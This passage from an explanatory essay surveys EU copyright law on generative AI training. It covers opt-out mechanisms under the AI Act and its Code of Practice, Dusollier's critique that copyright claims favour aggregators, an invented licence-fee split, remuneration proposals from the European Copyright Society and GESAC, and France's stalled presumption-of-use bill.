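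The European Copyright Society interprets both duties broadly. It argues that providers must publish the policy and keep it up to date, and that the summary should explain how and when they respected opt-outs. Article 53(1)(c), which requires the policy, does not limit disclosure to authorities that request it, as Article 53(1)(a) does for certain other documents. Under the Commission's July 2025 template, providers must list the main web domains they have scraped but not individual works, so a novelist may still be unable to tell whether a model was trained on her book.

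A provider that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act does not let authors claim damages, and anyone whose opt-out is ignored must still sue under national copyright law. The duties also do not cover organisations that collect data without providing models, such as LAION or Common Crawl, which copies web pages in bulk. Under recital 106, providers should comply with EU copyright law wherever they train their models, but the Society doubts that the article itself requires this, since copyright law does not normally apply abroad.

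### How to opt out

The Society lists four things about the opt-out that the law leaves unclear:

- Who may declare it? Collecting societies and publishing houses have begun to issue general reservations that resemble press releases.
- Does it have to come before the mining, or can it also come afterwards?
- Does it belong at the source, meaning the website that holds the work, or can a rightholder also use a form on the AI developer's own site?
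- Which technologies count, and who reviews the list so that no single one becomes compulsory?

The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show they comply with the AI Act, resolves part of the last question. Signatories promise to obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. They also promise to respect protocols from standards organisations and other widely used protocols generally agreed on in EU-level discussions.

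That agreement does not yet exist. De Champris reports that the Commission asked in early 2026 for views on possible solutions and planned two workshops, but participants disagreed so much at the first, in June, that the Commission postponed the second. He finds none of the seven solutions under discussion suitable and objects especially to metadata attached to individual files, because people can alter it and websites routinely strip it out. He also complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations from the workshops, though CCIA has an obvious interest in that complaint.

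The objection to metadata is reasonable, but robots.txt also has a serious weakness, because only the website's owner controls it. A songwriter whose lyrics appear on a hundred fan sites cannot edit any of those sites' files. The Code therefore gives website owners a dependable method but does not settle who may opt out or when.

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic moved ahead of the Commission on 30 October 2026, when they announced support for a signal that would let a website refuse all AI training with a few lines in robots.txt, without listing every company's crawler. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, notes that the proposal has no official standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops internet standards. It may still become the standard in practice, because all four companies have committed to support it by 2027. The signal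 covers only training, so a publisher cannot use it to allow ordinary search but refuse chatbot summaries of its articles, the use at issue in the dolphin case.

Szpunar, too, accepts robots.txt as a valid opt-out, according to the trade site KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026). He thinks even a sentence in a website's terms might be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. The Hamburg appeal court asked much the same question about the technology of 2021 and answered no. On this approach, more kinds of opt-out become valid as software improves, so a plain-language ban that had no effect when LAION downloaded Kneschke's picture could be valid today.

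### The reform debate

On 10 March 2026, the day the Court heard Like Company's case, Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI by 460 votes to 71. ITIF's *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026), which reports these figures, stresses that Parliament distinguished between questions about training and questions about outputs. ITIF, a Washington think tank, had reason to highlight this distinction because it wants the law to concentrate on harmful outputs and opposes broad compulsory licensing of training data. The resolution does not change the law, because only the Commission can propose EU legislation.

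The Commission has begun to consider doing so. It issued a call for evidence on 13 May 2026, according to the European Pirate Party's *Consultation Feedback* (2026). The call combines a review of the 2019 directive with what *Response of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Stout and Colagnelo, 2026) describes as a "contemplated targeted initiative". GESAC (2026), which represents 32 authors' societies with more than 1.2 million members, welcomed the call as a necessary first step towards additional legislation. CCIA Europe asked the Commission to leave the rules for AI as they are.

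Commentators agree more about the opt-out's practical defects. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta paid for, calls the EU's approach balanced but concludes that it can work only with standardised, machine-readable reservations and clear criteria for when they are valid. The Society had asked for much the same clarity in January 2025. Biga also doubts that "balance" is the right word, because easier access to training data always reduces the direct benefits to the data's owners. In his view, the legislator must decide how much economic growth to give up to strengthen the position of creators.

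## Would copyright claims against AI companies protect authors?

Stronger rights would help creators only if the money reached them, and Dusollier doubts that it would. She has argued in several talks that copyright owners who sue AI companies often borrow their reasoning from rights that protect investment. If courts accept that reasoning, the businesses that own large collections may gain more than the people who made the works. The short abstracts of these talks give the steps of her argument without the case law behind it, and she hedges most steps with "might", "could" or "arguably".

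### From single works to works in the mass

Dusollier had written the earliest of these abstracts by June 2024, for a talk at the European University Institute in Florence. She writes that generative AI makes only "computational use" of data and does not reproduce the expression in an image, so infringement actions "might lack legal ground". An image generator trained on a million photographs of harbours, for example, adjusts its weights to regularities such as upright masts and reflections in water, which no photographer owns.

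Claims about outputs have their own difficulties. In *The uneasy copyright claims against generative AI*, the abstract of a lecture announced for 5 March 2026 at Bournemouth University, Dusollier (2026) points out that copyright protects neither ideas nor style. A painter whose style a machine can imitate has no claim unless the output closely resembles a particular painting.

Dusollier argues that owners therefore complain instead that AI companies have captured the value of works in bulk. She compares this with the value-gap argument behind Article 17. Under ordinary copyright, a claimant must show that someone took the expression of a particular work. A related right requires less, since a record producer has a right in a recording however banal the song. If the wrong is taking the value of ten million pictures, the obvious claimant is the agency that collected them, and a photographer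 who took forty of them has little claim. Dusollier fears that copyright could dissolve into "an investment-related protection of aggregators of works".

Dusollier presented a related dilemma in London on 28 January 2026 with Nicolas Malevé, an artist and researcher. In *How AI Unmakes Images*, Dusollier and Malevé (2026) say that artists can either cling to a romantic picture of the solitary author, which gives them little influence over how AI platforms work, or bargain for "a fractional share of the extracted value", which may have unintended consequences for fairness and sustainability.

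### What the law covers and what it should cover

The first step of this argument seems to contradict the Opinion that Dusollier helped to draft, in which the European Copyright Society writes that mining protected content "appears in most cases to amount to reproducing a work".

The two texts can be reconciled. The Society's sentence describes EU law as it stands, and the Society concedes in the same Opinion that it is not obvious at first sight that the reproduction right applies to every case of training. A scholar can accept this account of the law and still think copyright ought to cover only uses where somebody perceives the expression. The Society's Opinions also represent the views of a majority of its members, so a drafter need not agree with every line.

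The "computational use" argument looks weaker as a forecast of what European courts would decide than it did in 2024. The Munich court has since found song lyrics in a model's weights, and Advocate General Szpunar accepts that training involves reproduction. Some of the copying is also conventional. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*, a report by the deputy Emmanuel Maurel (2026) for France's National Assembly, mentions an admission in American court proceedings that Anthropic had used millions of books downloaded from pirate libraries. Downloading a whole novel copies its expression, whatever the software does with it next. Dusollier's doubts are stronger against claims about style, or about a model from which nobody can retrieve the work.

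But her conclusion about aggregators doesn't depend on that first step. If every training copy needed permission, a developer that wanted millions of works would go to whoever could license millions at once. The Society describes this happening already, in deals that are often exclusive, while publishers, producers and collecting societies send creators new contracts and compete for the right to license their works for training. Maurel reports that the few French licences are mostly in the press, such as OpenAI's with the Le Monde group in March 2024 and Mistral AI's with Agence France-Presse in January 2025. They hardly exist elsewhere in the cultural sector. Aggregators may therefore benefit even under an orthodox reading of copyright.

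### Dividing a licence fee

Individual authors may receive little from licensing, as an invented example shows. A newspaper group licenses an archive of five million articles to an AI company for €10 million a year, or €2 per article. The group keeps half and pays the rest to its journalists, with the same amount for each article. The table shows the payment to one journalist who wrote 300 of them.

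| Invented case | Authors' share per article | Journalist's yearly income | Publisher's yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million fee, half to authors | €1 | €300 | €5 million |
| €10 million fee, three quarters to authors | €1.50 | €450 | €2.5 million |
| €100 million fee, half to authors | €10 | €3,000 | €50 million |

A much fairer split would cost the publisher half its income and bring the journalist another €150. Even a fee ten times as high wouldn't be enough for her to live on. Paying the author of an unsigned report from 1994 makes no economic sense if it costs more than a euro to find out who wrote it and where to send the money.

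Equal amounts per article are also arbitrary, since a long investigation may be worth more to a developer than a football result. The CSPLA, the French advisory council on which Dusollier sits, has studied how to value the material. Its economic analysis starts with a payment base linked to the exploiter's activity, allocates a share of it to those upstream, and then divides that share among works and rightholders. The size of the upstream share depends partly on professional habits and on "power relations between actors". Individual authors have little power in these relations, so even a sound method of valuing works would need rules about who gets paid.

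### What Article 18 could add

The Society looks for such rules in Article 18, the directive's principle of appropriate and proportionate pay. It derives three principles for AI:

1. Authors and performers should receive such pay for exploitation at every relevant stage, from training to the commercial use of the model and of generated content similar to their work.
2. A producer that licenses a collection as a training dataset must ensure that the people whose works are in it are paid.
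3. When a rightholder opts out of the general exception and then sells a licence for mining, authors and performers who transferred their rights to that rightholder should share in the proceeds.

The second and third principles fit Article 18 well, because it concerns creators who license or transfer their exclusive rights. The first fits less well. If the rightholder hasn't opted out, a developer can mine a work under Article 4 without a licence, so there is no fee to share. A songwriter also has no exclusive right over an output that resembles her work only in style. Article 18 can help an author claim part of a licence fee, but it can't make a developer buy a licence.

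The Society also recognises that payment for training on masses of works might be "rather minimal" or hard to determine, so it asks the EU and its member states to investigate other forms of compensation, without choosing one.

One option is a residual remuneration right, which lets authors claim payment even after transferring their exclusive rights. The journalist would no longer depend on her publisher's goodwill for her €300, though the right alone would not increase the sum. Another option is collective remuneration, which several member states already use in some form. A common body can spread the cost of tracing people over many works and payers.

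The Society's third suggestion, which lies outside copyright, is that AI companies could contribute to cultural funds or to the sectors they affect. The €5 million set aside for authors in the first invented case would pay for 250 grants of €20,000. Nobody would have to find out who wrote an unsigned report from 1994, but most of the journalists in the archive would get nothing, and some grants would go to people whose work no developer had used.

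Like the claims Dusollier criticises, all three options treat works in bulk. But the options direct money to creators by law instead of leaving it with whoever owns the collection. This seems to address her concern about aggregators better than her concern about what happens to the individual work. Her abstracts don't endorse any of the three.

### The case for enforceable payment

Authors' societies think the more immediate problem in Europe is that AI companies mostly pay nothing. In its June 2026 submission to the Commission, GESAC reports that some of its members found lyrics in "almost every" language model they tested. It adds that the few existing licences are between major rightholders and global AI companies, mainly as a result of American settlements, and that European authors and composers receive no money from them. This is close to Dusollier's account of who benefits, but GESAC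 concludes that creators need stronger rights.

GESAC proposes applying EU copyright law to every generative AI service available in the EU, wherever it was trained, and bases this on a CSPLA report from December 2025. Courts would presume that a service had used protected works if its provider refused to cooperate with rightholders or disclose its sources in detail. GESAC also wants AI services to pay for their outputs, as well as the platforms, broadcasters and public venues that use those outputs. It argues that AI output "necessarily uses and embodies protected works", even where no individual work is identifiable.

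That last argument is a clear example of the reasoning Dusollier describes, because it makes payment independent of any recognisable work. GESAC would reply that creators have long licensed mass uses collectively, through societies that represent authors and not investors. The distinction is fair, since a collecting society aggregates works too but does so to pay the people who made them. GESAC also campaigns against buy-out contracts, under which a creator gives up future income for a single payment, and the submission lists them as one of its two priorities. GESAC's proposed duty of cooperation is less reassuring, since AI companies would owe it to collecting societies and "main rightholders", which would leave out an illustrator who belongs to no society.

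GESAC cites several forecasts of creators' possible losses to AI output. Studies for Germany and France, Spain, and Denmark put possible losses for music at 27% or 28% by 2028 or 2030, and a worldwide study expects losses of 24% for music authors and 21% for audiovisual authors. All of these studies have links to authors' societies. In early figures from the streaming service Deezer, AI-generated tracks make up 44% of new uploads, but Maurel reports that they account for only 1% to 3% of listening. Few listeners seem to have swapped human songs for them so far. Shops that want cheap background music may be more willing to switch, and GESAC's members say they see businesses replace licensed music purely to avoid royalties.

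Dusollier objects to the legal theory and to who profits from it, but she doesn't argue for leaving authors unpaid. The Bournemouth abstract refers to "effective protection of creators, performers and their remuneration", and €300 is better than nothing.

### France's presumption of use

France has tried to make claims easier to prove. In June 2025, a CSPLA report by the professors Alexandra Bensamoun and Joëlle Farchy proposed a presumption of use, which Senator Laure Darcos and her colleagues turned into a bill. Sénat's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA* (2026) explains that an author must now prove that a company used her work, although only the company knows what it collected. Under the bill, she would need to show a clue that makes the use likely, such as a passage of her text in an answer, an output in her style, or an expert's findings about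 the model. A civil court would then presume that the company had used the work unless the company proved otherwise.

In March 2026, the Conseil d'État, which advises on draft laws, found no constitutional or European obstacle to the bill, subject to some adjustments. One resulting amendment replaced "exploited" with "used", because "exploited" refers to the reproduction right, which the Senate treats as a matter for the EU legislator alone.

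The bill has limits. Suppose a chatbot produces a lyric with a songwriter's favourite rhymes and images but none of her lines. Copyright does not protect her style, but style can serve as evidence, and a judge might find it likely that the company trained on her songs. The company can then admit the use and invoke Article 4. She would still need a valid opt-out, or proof that the company obtained her songs unlawfully or that the model contains them. The bill would help an individual author more than most proposals, because she needs only one work and one clue to begin. It does not specify how publishers and authors should divide any licence fee that follows.

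An opinion piece, Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), objects that the bill would require companies to prove a negative, which it considers impossible, and would multiply lawsuits and penalise French AI. The Sénat finds the first objection hard to accept from companies whose core business is processing data. Its answer is convincing for a developer that kept searchable records of its training data, but less so for one that built on somebody else's model and never had the records. Boero's *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (2026) reports that the industry has also warned, without giving an example, that some models could leave France.

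The Senate passed the bill unanimously in April 2026, and the National Assembly's culture committee then adopted it unchanged. Deputies ran out of time before reaching it in June (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale*). On 18 November the committee voted for a compromise amendment (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*), and the far-right Rassemblement National responded with sub-amendments that slowed the bill again. Deputies ran out of time again on 19 November, when the Socialist group set the agenda (Journal du Net, 2026, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*). The bill is not law, and if the Assembly passes an amended version, the Senate will have to consider it again.

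The senators behind the bill propose taxing AI companies' French turnover to compensate the cultural sector if the presumption doesn't bring those companies to negotiate. Like the Society's cultural funds, the tax would raise money without anyone having to prove that a particular work had been copied.
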